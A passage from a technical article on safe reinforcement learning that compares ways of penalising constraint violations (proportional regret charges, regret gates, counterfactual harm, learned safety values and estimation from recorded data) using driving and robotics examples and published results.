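The equivalence depends on where the sum starts and stops. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the potential must be zero in the final state of an episode. Suppose a training run reaches its time limit when the vehicle is 30 metres from the obstacle and still travelling at 20 metres per second. The unconditional penalty is zero because there has been no contact, but the vehicle has already received a proportional penalty of 10 for failing to brake. Setting V to zero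 at the cut-off would cancel the 10 and restore the equivalence. It would also let an agent escape the proportional penalty by stalling until the time limit, so here it seems better to keep that penalty and give up the equivalence.

V(starting state) is a constant only if the agent can't control where it starts. If a vehicle begins each day where it stopped the night before, it can choose to stop on the icy ramp, and a sum that restarts every morning does not penalise it for being there. The designer should treat the two days as one episode.

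The result also explains why counting refusal as an alternative made the two penalties identical for the icy-ramp delivery. Before the vehicle accepts the job, V is zero, so the constant is zero too.

### What the proportional charge does change

If the optimal policies are the same, the argument for a proportional penalty must depend on how easily the agent learns and whether it can meet its constraint.

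The agent receives the proportional penalty when it makes the mistake. In the braking example, the unconditional penalty arrives on contact, so the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier action was to blame. The proportional penalty arrives when the vehicle fails to brake. This makes credit assignment more efficient, which *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) argues is the main benefit of potential-based shaping.

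*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines an extreme version, in which the agent's entire reward is the negative of each action's regret, with regret calculated from reward instead of violations. In every state the best action scores zero and worse actions score less, so even an agent that considers only the immediate reward can choose correctly. When there is a separate task reward, as in the driving examples, the agent has to plan ahead for that reward but not for the violations.

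Wiewiora's result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* suggests a more modest benefit. He proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial action values equal the potential. A vehicle with the proportional charge therefore learns much as it would from an unconditional penalty if it knew from the outset how much violation was unavoidable in each state. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that this holds for neural networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute level of the action values. He also notes that shaping theory does not predict how fast an agent will learn, so experiments are needed to determine whether the charge speeds up training.

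The effect on noise depends on how the designer calculates regret. In the pothole example, both routes have zero regret, so the regret penalty is always zero and adds no noise, whereas the unconditional penalty had a standard deviation of 5. But calculating regret this way requires Q, an average over everything that might happen after the vehicle picks a route.

It is often easier to use the outcome that occurred and penalise c + V(next state) − V(s). Since V is 0.5 at the start, the vehicle gets a penalty of 5 on trips with a pothole and a bonus of 5 on trips without one, so the standard deviation is still 5. The episode's total penalty always equals the actual violation cost minus a constant, so this version cannot reduce the noise in the total.

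Unlike the version based on Q, the noisy version preserves the ranking of policies even if the designer's estimate of V is wrong, because Ng and colleagues' result holds for any potential. The designer will usually improve this estimate during training. Bahrpeyma describes an extension by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) that allows the potential to change, provided each step subtracts the potential that was current when the agent left the old state and adds the one that was current when it reached the new state. Systems that store and reuse past experience can break this rule by recalculating only one of the two.

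A designer can also make a short-sighted agent more careful by changing when it receives the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 10 for a collision 100 steps away is worth about 0.0003 when the agent makes the decision. If the designer calculates regret without discounting and applies it at the decision, the agent receives the full penalty of 10. This changes the optimal policy because the agent's discounting no longer applies to violations, which is what the designer wants here.

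The benefit is clearest for constraints with an adjustable multiplier. In the earlier example of a runaway multiplier, the limit was 0.05 but no policy could get its average violation cost below 0.2. The safest policy has zero regret, so if the designer applies the limit to regret instead, that policy is 0.05 below the limit and the multiplier falls.

This is the same as a limit of 0.25 on violation cost, except that nobody has to choose 0.25 in advance, and the allowance adjusts when the mix of starting situations changes. It also satisfies Belouadah and colleagues' assumption that some policy can meet the limit with a margin to spare. However, if the designer sets V at 0.1 when it is really 0.2, the safest policy appears to have a regret of 0.1, and the multiplier again grows without bound.

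### Weaker comparators

The cancellation also works when the comparator is not the best available policy. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) states the performance-difference lemma for any pair of fixed policies and any reward. If the designer compares each action with following a default policy from then on, the differences add up to the agent's violation cost minus a constant, the default policy's violation cost. But some of the differences are now negative, because the agent can do better than the default, and the equivalence holds only if the agent receives a bonus for these.

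Most proposals set negative differences to zero, which can change the optimal policy. Suppose the default on the ramp is ordinary braking, with a violation cost of 0.4. The vehicle can also pump its brakes, which lowers the violation cost to 0.1 but wears the tyres and reduces the reward by 1.

| Penalty | Score for ordinary braking | Score for pumping the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | −4 | −2 |
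| Difference from default, with bonuses | 0 | 2 |
| Difference from default, never below zero | 0 | −1 |

Without the bonus, the vehicle has no reason to do better than the default, so it saves its tyres and accepts the extra violation.

### When to read the gate

The effect of a gate depends heavily on when the designer measures the agent's regret. If the designer makes the obvious choice and measures it when the violation happens, the vehicle gets no penalty on the fast trip. Contact is already certain by then, so regret is zero and the gate stays closed. Fast driving then scores 3 and slow driving scores 1, so the agent learns to drive fast and hits an obstacle on half of its trips.

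If the designer evaluates the gate when the vehicle chooses its speed, the regret of driving fast is 0.5. The penalty is 5, and driving fast scores −2. V is zero at this point, so the gate and the proportional charge give the same penalty.

Evaluating the gate at contact is lenient, and it also creates a bad incentive. An agent trained this way receives no penalty for a violation in a state with no way out, even if its own earlier actions led it there. It therefore has an incentive to enter such states whenever they lie on the way to a reward.

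Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, define safe actions in a way that rules this out. Working backwards from the end of the episode, they count an action as safe only if its own expected cost is within the limit and every state it could lead to has a safe action. Driving fast therefore counts as unsafe when the agent chooses it, because it can lead to a state where contact is certain. But the definition ignores how likely such a state is. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a state with no safe action counts as unsafe, even though its regret would be at most a millionth of the cost of a contact.

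Applying the gate at every decision creates a different problem, because the full penalty can count more than once. Suppose a vehicle passes up two chances to brake, and the penalty for one contact is 10. Missing the first chance raises the lowest achievable probability of contact from 0 to 0.5, and missing the second raises it from 0.5 to 1. The proportional penalties are 5 and 5, which add up to the penalty for one contact. With a gate, they are 5 and 10, a total of 15, or one and a half times the penalty for one contact.

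To avoid this, the designer can record that an avoidable mistake has opened the gate and penalise the actual violation once, when it happens. The record must expire when the agent returns to safety, as it does in Herlau's method for assigning blame. Otherwise a vehicle that drove too fast in the morning would be penalised for hitting an unavoidable pothole in the afternoon.

### What a threshold lets through

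Designers may want a threshold above zero because estimates of regret are imprecise, but small lapses then go unpunished however many there are. With a threshold of 0.01, an agent could take 100 steps that each have a regret just under 0.01, adding almost one contact to its expected violation cost, and receive no penalty.

Suppose that following the car in front slightly too closely earns a vehicle an extra 0.05 per step and has a regret of 0.0099. With a proportional penalty, the vehicle would lose 0.099 per step by doing this, so it keeps its distance. With the gate, it follows closely for all 100 steps and gains 5, while causing expected violations that the designer counts as a loss of 9.9. The designer can prevent this by adding up regret over the episode and opening the gate when the total passes the threshold.

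*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses the same arithmetic in a method called SAILR, which seems to be the closest published method to a penalty gated by regret. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking, and an estimate of the probability of a violation after each action. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the program subtracts the backup policy's estimated probability of a violation from that of the proposed action. If the difference is above a threshold, the backup policy takes over. In the agent's training data, the episode ends there with a penalty of 1.

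Wagener and colleagues chose a difference over a plain limit on the probability of a violation so that the gate switches off where the backup policy is useless. If a crash is equally likely whether or not the vehicle brakes, the difference is zero and the agent is free to try something else, whereas a plain limit would block every action in that state.

They prove that the trained policy is nearly as safe as the backup policy. The bound on the difference includes the threshold divided by one minus the discount factor. With a threshold of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this term is 1, and because their violation costs are probabilities, the bound then guarantees nothing. A useful threshold has to be much smaller than the risk the designer will accept over a whole episode.

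SAILR also avoids the problem of choosing a penalty weight. In every state, at least one action is no riskier than the backup policy, so the agent can always avoid the penalty. Wagener and colleagues prove that the optimal policy in the modified task therefore never triggers the gate, however small the penalty. If a rule penalised every action in some state, an agent might still go there if the rewards on the way outweighed the penalty.

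These guarantees reduce the agent's reward by an amount that depends on how often the best policy would have triggered the gate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100. If the best policy triggers the gate with a discounted probability of 1%, the agent could lose up to 2 of those 100.

In simulated robotics tasks, SAILR led to far fewer violations during training than standard safe-learning methods did. But the backup policy also intervened to prevent violations, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalty is the same size for every blocked action, so the agent does not learn that some mistakes are worse than others.

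### Expected regret and counterfactual harm

The penalties so far compare averages: the designer works out the expected violation cost of each course of action and then takes the difference. Richens and colleagues compare outcomes one case at a time. They define the counterfactual harm of an action as the amount by which the default action would have left someone better off in the same circumstances, counting cases where it would have left them worse off as zero, and then averaging. In terms of violation costs:

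harm = average of max(0, agent's cost − default's cost in the same circumstances)

Expected regret and harm can differ. Suppose the default action always has a violation cost of 0.5, while the agent's action has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both actions have an expected cost of 0.5, so expected regret is 0. But half of the time the agent's cost is 0.5 higher than the default's, so the harm is 0.25.

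Richens and colleagues define benefit the same way, but for cases where the agent does better, and prove that an action's expected utility minus the default's equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Here the benefit is also 0.25, so the two cancel in regret, which measures only the difference.

Harm is also harder to measure. If the default's cost is 0 or 1 with equal chance as well, the harm depends on how the two actions' outcomes are correlated. It is 0 if both actions always succeed or fail in the same circumstances, 0.25 if they are independent, and 0.5 if one always fails when the other succeeds. In all three cases, an experimenter who tried each action many times would see each action fail about half the time, so the designer needs a causal model of why the outcomes occur.

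Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the harm from the person's utility. In their example, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain.

An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000. An assistant that also penalises variance never makes the clever trade, and above a certain level of caution it reduces or cancels the investment. It treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them, much as an unconditional penalty counts an unavoidable pothole against the agent. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return. It makes the clever trade if it is cautious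 enough about harm, and otherwise multiplies the investment.

Their main theorem is about factual objectives, which depend only on the circumstances, the action and what actually happened. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action would have done less harm with at least as much expected utility. They prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent that maximises the objective may choose a strictly harmful action, even if it retrains in the new conditions. The theorem requires a default and at least two other actions, none of which has a worst outcome at least as good as another's best outcome. An agent that maximises utility minus a multiple of the harm never chooses a strictly harmful action.

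An unconditional penalty is a factual objective. A penalty proportional to expected regret ranks policies in the same order, so the theorem applies to it too. Penalising regret does not make an agent averse to harm in Richens and colleagues' sense, even though regret and harm both involve a comparison with an alternative. However, the theorem shows only that a damaging change exists, not how likely one is.

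Penalising harm has its own drawback, because it can lead the agent to choose an action with a higher expected violation cost. Suppose the default still costs 0.5 every time, and another action costs 1 with a probability of 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The other action has the lower expected cost, 0.4, but its harm is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the agent's only penalty is 10 times the harm, the penalty is 2 for the better action and 0 for the default, so the agent chooses the default. Richens and colleagues' formula reduces this problem by keeping the outcome itself in the utility. If utility is minus the violation cost, the agent chooses the better action as long as the harm is multiplied by less than 0.5.

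A preference for the default can make sense when different people bear the violations. A treatment may kill some patients and save others, and a doctor may reasonably refuse to trade one group for the other. The preference is harder to defend when all the violations damage the same thing, such as dents in one car's bumper.

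## Estimating avoidability with a simulator or a learned safety value

All of these penalties depend on the violation cost that the comparator would have had in the agent's place, which training does not produce by itself. A designer with a simulator can put the comparator in that place and measure the cost. Without a simulator, the designer has to train a model to predict it.

### Rerunning the same situation

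A simulator works out the next state from the current state, the agent's action and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice. If it saves the disturbances, the comparison takes six steps:

1. Run the agent and record every state, action and disturbance.
2. Return to a state that the agent visited and put the comparator in control.
3. Run the simulator for a few steps with the recorded disturbances.
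4. Add an estimate of the violation still to come after the last of those steps.
5. Subtract the comparator's violation cost from the agent's.
6. Repeat this for every state the agent visited.

Whether a violation was avoidable can depend on the recorded disturbances. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second hits an obstacle that was 45 metres away when it came into view. The road was wet on that trip, so the vehicle could brake at only 4 metres per second squared and needed 50 metres to stop. On a normal road it could have braked at 5 metres per second squared and stopped in 40 metres. A rerun that replaces the wet road with a normal one would therefore make the collision look avoidable, even though the vehicle could not have stopped in time.

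Reusing the disturbances can also remove noise. In the pothole example, the unconditional penalty had a standard deviation of 5. If the designer reruns the trip on the other route with a fresh draw for the pothole and penalises the difference, the standard deviation rises to about 7. If the rerun keeps the recorded pothole, the vehicle hits it on both routes or on neither, so the difference is always zero.

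A real vehicle doesn't record the disturbances it meets, so the designer has to infer them. If full braking should have slowed the vehicle at 5 metres per second squared but slowed it at only 4, the road was probably slippery. Several explanations often fit, so the designer reruns the situation under a sample of them.

Step 4 is necessary because long reruns take a lot of compute and short ones miss violations that happen after they end. Suppose the obstacle is 38 metres away on a normal road, and the designer reruns 2.5 seconds of full braking. By then the vehicle has covered 34.4 metres and slowed to 7.5 metres per second. It hasn't hit the obstacle yet, but it will, because it needs another 5.6 metres to stop and has only 3.6.

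*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in an experiment that constrained the horizontal position of a simulated running robot, which changes only after the robot's speed does. None of the alternative trajectories selected in that experiment violated the constraint at the first step, but the violation rate had reached 0.83 by the last step.

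Vaskov and colleagues complete the rerun with a safety value, a learned estimate of the violation still to come from a state. They start with the safety value of the last state in the rerun and work backwards:

estimate(state) = max(violation now, γ × [b × estimate(next state) + (1 − b) × safety value(next state)])

Here γ is the discount factor, and b is at least 0 and less than 1. The formula takes a maximum because a path is judged by its worst moment rather than by the sum of its violations. Raising b shifts weight from the safety value, which averages over the disturbances that might have occurred, to the rerun, which uses the disturbances that did occur.

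### Training against a default policy

Vaskov and colleagues believed they were the first to apply counterfactual reasoning to constrained reinforcement learning. They compare the agent with a default policy and consider three ways of using that policy.

The simplest approach is to require that the agent's average violation is no higher than the default's. The agent can always meet this limit by copying the default. But the average covers all starting states, so an agent that does better than the default on the icy ramp can drive recklessly elsewhere and still meet the limit.

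Their next constraint applies at every state the agent visits. They call it the clipped conditional average treatment effect:

effect = agent's expected violation − max(0, default's expected violation)

A violation can be negative, which means the agent has room to spare. If the default stops 5 metres short of an obstacle, its violation is −5. Without clipping, an agent that stopped 1 metre short would count as 4 metres worse, although neither hit anything. Clipping raises the −5 to zero, so the agent only has to avoid violating the constraint more than the default does.

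This effect still averages over disturbances, so an agent can offset extra violations on wet roads with fewer on dry ones. The third constraint closes that gap by using counterfactual harm, which compares the two policies under matching disturbances:

harm = average of max(0, agent's violation − max(0, default's violation under matching disturbances))

The formula uses the definition of Richens and colleagues with two changes. It clips the default's violation, and it follows the consequences indefinitely, because a vehicle may take several steps to reach a state with no way out. The designer can also count harmful cases regardless of how large the harm is, which turns the constraint into a limit on the probability of harm.

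Vaskov and colleagues train the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The agent runs for 24 steps, and the program then reruns the default for a few steps from each state the agent visited. Separate critics learn to predict the reward, the agent's violation, the default's violation and the harm. Each action's score is its reward advantage minus a multiplier times the amount by which its harm exceeded the harm critic's prediction.

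The constraint requires zero harm. A policy that copies the default can achieve this, so the constraint stays feasible even when violations are unavoidable. However, harm is never negative, so under the usual update rule the multiplier can rise but never fall. Any harm remaining from estimation errors or random exploration keeps raising it. A small positive limit would let the multiplier fall when harm is below that limit.

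### What the rover and the trailer showed

The rover had to drive round a U-shaped corridor and stop at a goal, on a surface whose grip varied between runs. Its default policy was to brake as hard as possible while steering towards the centre. In the other task, a tractor had to park a trailer whose wheelbase varied and which it could not observe directly. The tractor's default policy was to brake as hard as possible and hold the steering still. In this task, the size of a violation increased with impact speed.

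Vaskov and colleagues tested each trained policy from 20,000 random starts in each task. In the table, success is the percentage of runs that reached the goal safely, counting only starts from which the default policy avoids a violation. Harm is the percentage of runs in which the agent did worse than the default policy.

| What the constraint limits | Training starts | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Trailer: success | Trailer: harm |
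|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of violation | Safe only | 96 | 5 | 91 | 16 |
| Probability of violation | Anywhere | 97 | 4 | 92 | 19 |
| Size of violation | Anywhere | 96 | 6 | 79 | 23 |
| Clipped average effect | Anywhere | 97 | 5 | 90 | 14 |
| Probability of harm | Anywhere | 99 | 2 | 93 | 17 |
| Size of harm | Anywhere | 96 | 5 | 93 | 11 |

Harm constraints worked best in both tasks, with a limit on the probability of harm doing best for the rover and a limit on the size of harm doing best for the trailer. Vaskov and colleagues explain that matching the default's impact speed with the trailer requires exactly the maximum braking, which a policy that samples actions from a normal distribution rarely chooses. The agent therefore almost always does slightly worse than the default once a collision is certain, and a constraint that ignores size counts this the same as a serious mistake.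 With the rover, the agent can avoid harm entirely by steering towards the centre.

The trailer results also show the weakness of averaging over starts. The agent with a limit on the average size of violations met its constraint but had the lowest success rate, 79%. The size-of-harm version had the fewest and least severe violations.

The differences in success are small, at two percentage points for the rover and one for the trailer after rounding. With this many test starts, the sampling error of each figure is only about 0.2 points, but the main text reports no repeated training runs, and two runs of the same algorithm can easily differ by a point or two. When a policy got worse towards the end of training, Vaskov and colleagues also went back to the saved version with the fewest violations, which makes the final figures harder to compare. The drop in harm from 16% or 19% to 11% is more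 convincing, although the winning method was trained on that quantity.

Some of the improvement may also come from a stricter limit rather than from the counterfactual comparison, which leaves out unavoidable violations. The harm versions had a limit of zero, whereas the two versions that limited ordinary violations from any start only had to match the default's average. For the rover, that average was a very loose limit because the default violates the constraint from about half of the starts. The version with safe starts also had a limit of zero, but it trained on an easier set of situations. Vaskov and colleagues suggest that agents learn the edge of the viable states better when they are penalised only for causing or worsening a violation, but they don't test this separately.

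The rover's program simulated five extra steps for the reruns for each step the agent took, yet training took only 5% longer. For the trailer, with four extra steps, training took 25% longer. Both figures include the time for the additional critics. The reruns would lengthen training much more if the simulator were slow relative to the rest of the training, or if violations took a long time to develop.

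In both tasks, the program could read the disturbances directly from the simulator, so the tests give little evidence of how well the method works when a designer has to infer them. The default policies were also simple and designed by hand. In the trailer task, the default only braked, and the trained agents sometimes avoided violations that it did not. Judging an agent against this default would excuse a violation in any of these cases, even though it was avoidable. Vaskov and colleagues note that a default with evasive steering would have left fewer such cases.

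*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses individual harm to train a policy. The method estimates the harm at each data point, subtracts a penalty for it from the recorded outcome, and trains a policy on the adjusted outcomes. In simulations, this reduced harm while keeping outcomes relatively high. Because the method changes the outcomes and not the learning algorithm, a designer can combine it with other algorithms.

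### Looking for the best action in hindsight

A designer can also search for the action that would have worked best, instead of rerunning one default policy. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model that does this for robots that push and grasp objects. The model uses a recorded attempt to infer lasting properties, such as mass and friction, and the random disturbance on that attempt. It then predicts what every other candidate action would have done under the same conditions.

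The estimate for an alternative action is the real outcome plus the difference the model predicts between the two actions. This limits the effect of the model's errors, because an error that affects both predictions equally cancels out. For example, the model might predict that the robot's push moves a block 10 centimetres and that a harder push moves it 14. If the block really moved 8 centimetres, the estimate for the harder push is 8 + (14 − 10) = 12 centimetres.

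After each attempt, the model calculates a hindsight regret:

hindsight regret = highest expected return of any candidate plan − expected return of the plan used

Both expectations are over the physical conditions that the model infers from the attempt. The regret is positive if a different action would have prevented the failure and zero if no action could have, so Yang and colleagues use it to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

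This regret measures lost return, not extra violation cost, so it cleanly separates avoidable from unavoidable failures only if the return depends on failure alone. If a robot was certain to drop a block but could have used less energy beforehand, its hindsight regret is positive even though the drop was unavoidable. A designer who wants to base a penalty on this idea should apply the same calculation to violation cost alone.

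Yang and colleagues do not use the regret as a penalty. The robot's next attempt starts from the best plan in hindsight, with the same inferred mass and friction but a newly drawn disturbance. The robot also learns a policy that weights actions by an exponential function of how much better they would have done. Actions that would have led to a collision go into a safety check for later decisions.

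Drawing a new disturbance for the next attempt is sensible, because the robot could not have known the old one in advance. A penalty based on the same regret, like any comparison made in hindsight, would not protect the robot from being penalised for failing to anticipate the disturbance.

Checking the predictions is a more basic difficulty. Yang and colleagues prove that recorded outcomes are not enough to determine what a different action would have done on a particular occasion. They give an example of two models that agree on the range of outcomes for each action, even though switching actions never changes the outcome in one model and always reverses it in the other.

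They add a check in which the model predicts the result of a different action, infers the physical conditions from that prediction, and has to recover the real outcome. But both models in their example would pass this check, since each can be run backwards without error. The remaining evidence has to come from the assumed physical structure or from a simulator that can restart the same situation with a different action. Yang and colleagues describe experiments with such a simulator but report no results.

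### Learning a safety value

When reruns are impractical, a learned safety value can replace them. The standard training method compares predictions one step apart. *Feasible Actor-Critic* moves the predicted violation cost of an action towards this target:

target = violation cost now + γ × predicted cost of the next action in the next state

The next action comes from the agent's current policy, so the safety value predicts what the agent will do, not what it could do. If an agent never brakes, then at 50 metres from the obstacle its safety value already predicts a collision, and the prediction is the same after it fails to brake. A designer who based the penalty on the change in safety value, which is zero here, would create a false excuse by counting an avoidable violation as unavoidable.

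To measure avoidability, the next action in the target has to be the safest one available. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding equation for the worst violation along a path, in an environment without random disturbances:

V(state) = max(violation now, lowest V of any next state the agent can reach)

If the violation is the speed at impact, V is 0 at 50 metres from the obstacle and 10 at 30 metres, so failing to brake in time has a regret of 10.

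If the penalty is based on the worst violation instead of the total, the cancellation that made a proportional penalty equivalent to an unconditional one no longer works. If the vehicle recovers and then causes another avoidable impact at 10 metres per second, its regrets add up to 20, but the worst violation in the episode is still 10. To restore the cancellation, the designer would have to include the worst violation so far in the state.

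Yu and colleagues do not train their agent on the safest-action equation, because a policy that always minimises violations neglects its task. They learn the worst violation under the current policy instead. Their target for each prediction is:

target = (1 − γ) × violation now + γ × max(violation now, prediction for the next state)

Under fairly strict conditions, training provably converges to a locally optimal policy that stays safe from every state where this is possible, provided that the starting states cover all such states. At that point, the policy's safety value shows from which states a violation can be avoided. Earlier in training, it also reflects the policy's remaining mistakes.

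In a simple test, the agent controlled a point moving along a line with limited acceleration. The learned set of feasible states closely matched one that Yu and colleagues calculated numerically. In a harder test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that extended beyond the permitted range of heights. The drone learned to follow the part of the circle inside the range without violating the limits. It correctly treated positions near the upper or lower limit as infeasible if it was moving towards that limit too fast. But the method caused more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set.

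### What to do when there is no way out

Once an algorithm has identified an infeasible state, it needs a rule for acting there. Yu and colleagues drop the reward and minimise the worst violation. They do not know in advance which states are infeasible, so they use per-state multipliers with a high maximum. In an infeasible state, the violation eventually outweighs the reward, so the agent brakes on the icy ramp.

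Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) do the opposite in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, where the algorithm works backwards from unsafe states and marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has some chance of leading to another marked state. In a marked state, the agent ignores safety costs and maximises its reward, so on the icy ramp it would slide.

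This has little effect in the setting that Xiong and colleagues study. They assume that the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid every unsafe state with certainty, so a fully trained agent never enters a marked state. The rule becomes dangerous where outside forces can push the agent into a marked state. Like the definition of safe actions by Zuo and colleagues, the marking also does not account for how likely a violation is, so even a tiny unavoidable risk would remove the agent's incentive to avoid violations.

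During training, their algorithm treats actions as safe until experience shows otherwise, so it tends to mistake infeasible states for feasible ones rather than the reverse. If a designer used its map to decide on penalties, most early errors would penalise the agent for violations it could not have avoided.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* uses a softer rule. It converts the current violation into a number u, which is 0 when the agent satisfies every constraint and approaches 1 as the violation gets worse. The long-term risk F then satisfies:

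F(state) = u + γ × (1 − u) × expected F(next state)

The factor (1 − u) reduces the influence of later events once a violation has begun, which keeps a bad situation from dominating training. With a discount factor of 0.99, differences between actions are scaled to 99% of their size when u is 0 and to about 10% when u is 0.9.

However, the factor depends on how severe the current violation is, not on whether the agent can still do something about it. A vehicle that has left the road at high speed may be able to steer away from a tree, but the training signal for doing so is weak. According to the same paper, its signal is better for avoiding violations than for recovering from them. On an emergency-braking problem, its agent remained feasible in every state tested and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average.

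*Feasible Actor-Critic* treats a state as infeasible if its multiplier keeps growing. In practice, it uses a cut-off of 2, based on the scale of the value functions, so another task would need a different cut-off. It uses the multiplier rather than the safety value because an accurate safety value is hard to learn, and because a predicted violation might only mean that the current policy is poor.

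In one illustration, a robot's multiplier rose above 2 as moving blocks came close. The robot turned round and waited, the blocks moved away, and the multiplier fell. It is hard to tell from this whether the state was really infeasible and the robot was lucky, or the label was wrong.

The evidence for safer behaviour is stronger. On two navigation tasks with moving or fixed obstacles, the method broke the safety limit in 3 and 8 of 100 test episodes, while three standard methods did so in 47 to 77. It also collected less reward than the others. These results don't measure how often the multiplier classifies a state correctly, which a conditional penalty would depend on. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that methods in this family, including *Feasible Actor-Critic*, offer no rigorous guarantee that an agent will stay safe.

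### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Searching for the best available action creates a bias that a fixed default avoids. The designer estimates each action's violation cost and uses the lowest estimate as the comparator. An estimate is more likely to be the lowest if its error is negative, so the comparator tends to be lower than the true cost of any action.

Suppose that five actions have the same true violation cost, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the five errors is about −0.116 on average. No other choice would have been safer, but the agent's estimated regret still averages 0.116. With a penalty weight of 10, the agent loses an average of 1.16 per decision. Over three decisions it loses about 3.5, which is more than the reward of 3 for a delivery.

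The bias increases with the number of actions, from 0.056 with 2 actions to 0.187 with 20 and 0.251 with 100. If the errors are redrawn for each decision, the average penalty is the same for every action in the example, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But it lowers the value of the state, so the agent learns to avoid states with many actions or little data, even if they are safe.

If the errors persist, as they can in a neural network, the agent learns to pick the action with the lowest estimated cost. Its estimated regret is then zero by definition, so the method can wrongly treat a violation as unavoidable when the action's true cost is much higher than its estimate.

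A gate reduces the number of false penalties only if its threshold is well above the noise. In the example with five actions and fresh errors, a threshold of 0.1 lets the penalty through in about half of all decisions. A threshold of 0.3 reduces this to about 5%, but also leaves real lapses with a regret of up to 0.3 unpenalised.

More data reduces the bias slowly. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the designer needs about 135 times as much data to reduce the false regret from 0.116 to 0.01.

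Testing all the actions under the same disturbances usually takes less computation. Yang and colleagues show that if two plans have equally variable returns with a correlation of ρ, using shared draws multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ. The same reasoning applies to violation costs. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors of all five actions, the false regret falls from 0.116 to about 0.037. Sharing draws only removes errors that the actions have in common. If the simulator makes swerving look safer than it is, that error remains however many draws the actions share.

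Another remedy is to make two independent sets of estimates, one to choose the comparator and the other to measure its cost and the agent's. The comparator's measured cost is then correct on average, and in the example the average regret is zero. But individual regret estimates still fall above and below zero, and if the designer sets the negative ones to zero, the average rises above zero again, to about 0.045. The method also excuses some avoidable violations, because the chosen comparator may not be the best action when the true costs differ.

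The designer can err further towards leniency by using a deliberately high estimate of the comparator's cost, for instance two standard errors above the measured one. The agent is then penalised only when the evidence against it is fairly strong. This is fairer to an agent in an unfamiliar situation, but it also encourages the agent to take risks in such situations.

Using a fixed default removes the search and its selection bias, but not the bias from discarding negative differences. If the agent and the default have the same true cost and each estimate has an independent error of 0.1, the average estimated harm is still about 0.056. This bias affects the harm constraint of Vaskov and colleagues wherever it relies on learned values.

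A designer mainly worried about false blame can avoid both biases by basing the proportional charge on each step's actual outcome, with no gate and no clipping. This version tolerates errors in the safety value but does not reduce the noise over a whole episode.

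## Estimating avoidability from recorded data

Many designers have no simulator, only records of past decisions, such as a fleet's driving logs or a hospital's files. Each record contains the situation, the action someone took and the result, but not the result a different action would have had on the same occasion. The designer can't rerun the occasion to find out, because nobody recorded its disturbances.

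### The same averages, different harm

Suppose a company runs a trial in which chance decides whether a vehicle brakes or swerves when an obstacle appears. Braking is the default. It avoids contact in 60% of cases and swerving does so in 70%. For 100 typical cases, let h be the number in which braking would have avoided contact and swerving would not:

| | Swerving avoids contact | Swerving ends in contact | Total |
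|---|---|---|---|
| Braking avoids contact | 60 − h | h | 60 |
| Braking ends in contact | 10 + h | 30 − h | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The trial measures only the totals, which fit every value of h from 0 to 30, so braking could have prevented anywhere from none to all of the 30 contacts that follow swerving. A larger trial would measure the totals more precisely but would not narrow this range.

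The harm rate is the share of cases in which an action turns out worse than the default, here h out of 100. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website where 50% of users click on a link under both the old design and the new one. The new design may affect nobody, or it may cause everyone who wouldn't have clicked to click and everyone who would have clicked not to. Kallus proves that data can determine the harm rate only in special cases, such as when one of the actions always has the same result. If swerving always ended in contact, h would be 60.

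This problem affects counterfactual harm but not expected regret, which depends only on each action's total expected violation cost (0.3 for swerving and 0.4 for braking).

When violations vary in size, recorded data similarly narrow avoidability only to a range. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, use limits that depend only on how often each action's outcome falls below each possible level. For example, if 80% of braking vehicles and 50% of swerving vehicles either miss the obstacle or hit it at less than 5 metres per second, swerving must be worse than braking in at least 30% of cases.

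Recording more about each case narrows the range. Suppose half the trips in the trial were on wet, quiet roads, where braking works badly and the next lane is usually empty, and the other half were on dry, busy roads.

| Road | Braking avoids contact | Swerving avoids contact | Possible harm rate of swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet and quiet | 30% | 90% | 0% to 10% |
| Dry and busy | 90% | 50% | 40% to 50% |
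| Both, with conditions recorded | 60% | 70% | 20% to 30% |
| Both, with conditions not recorded | 60% | 70% | 0% to 30% |

The lower limit has risen from 0% to 20%. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) points out that this limit must be above zero for the data to establish that harm occurred.

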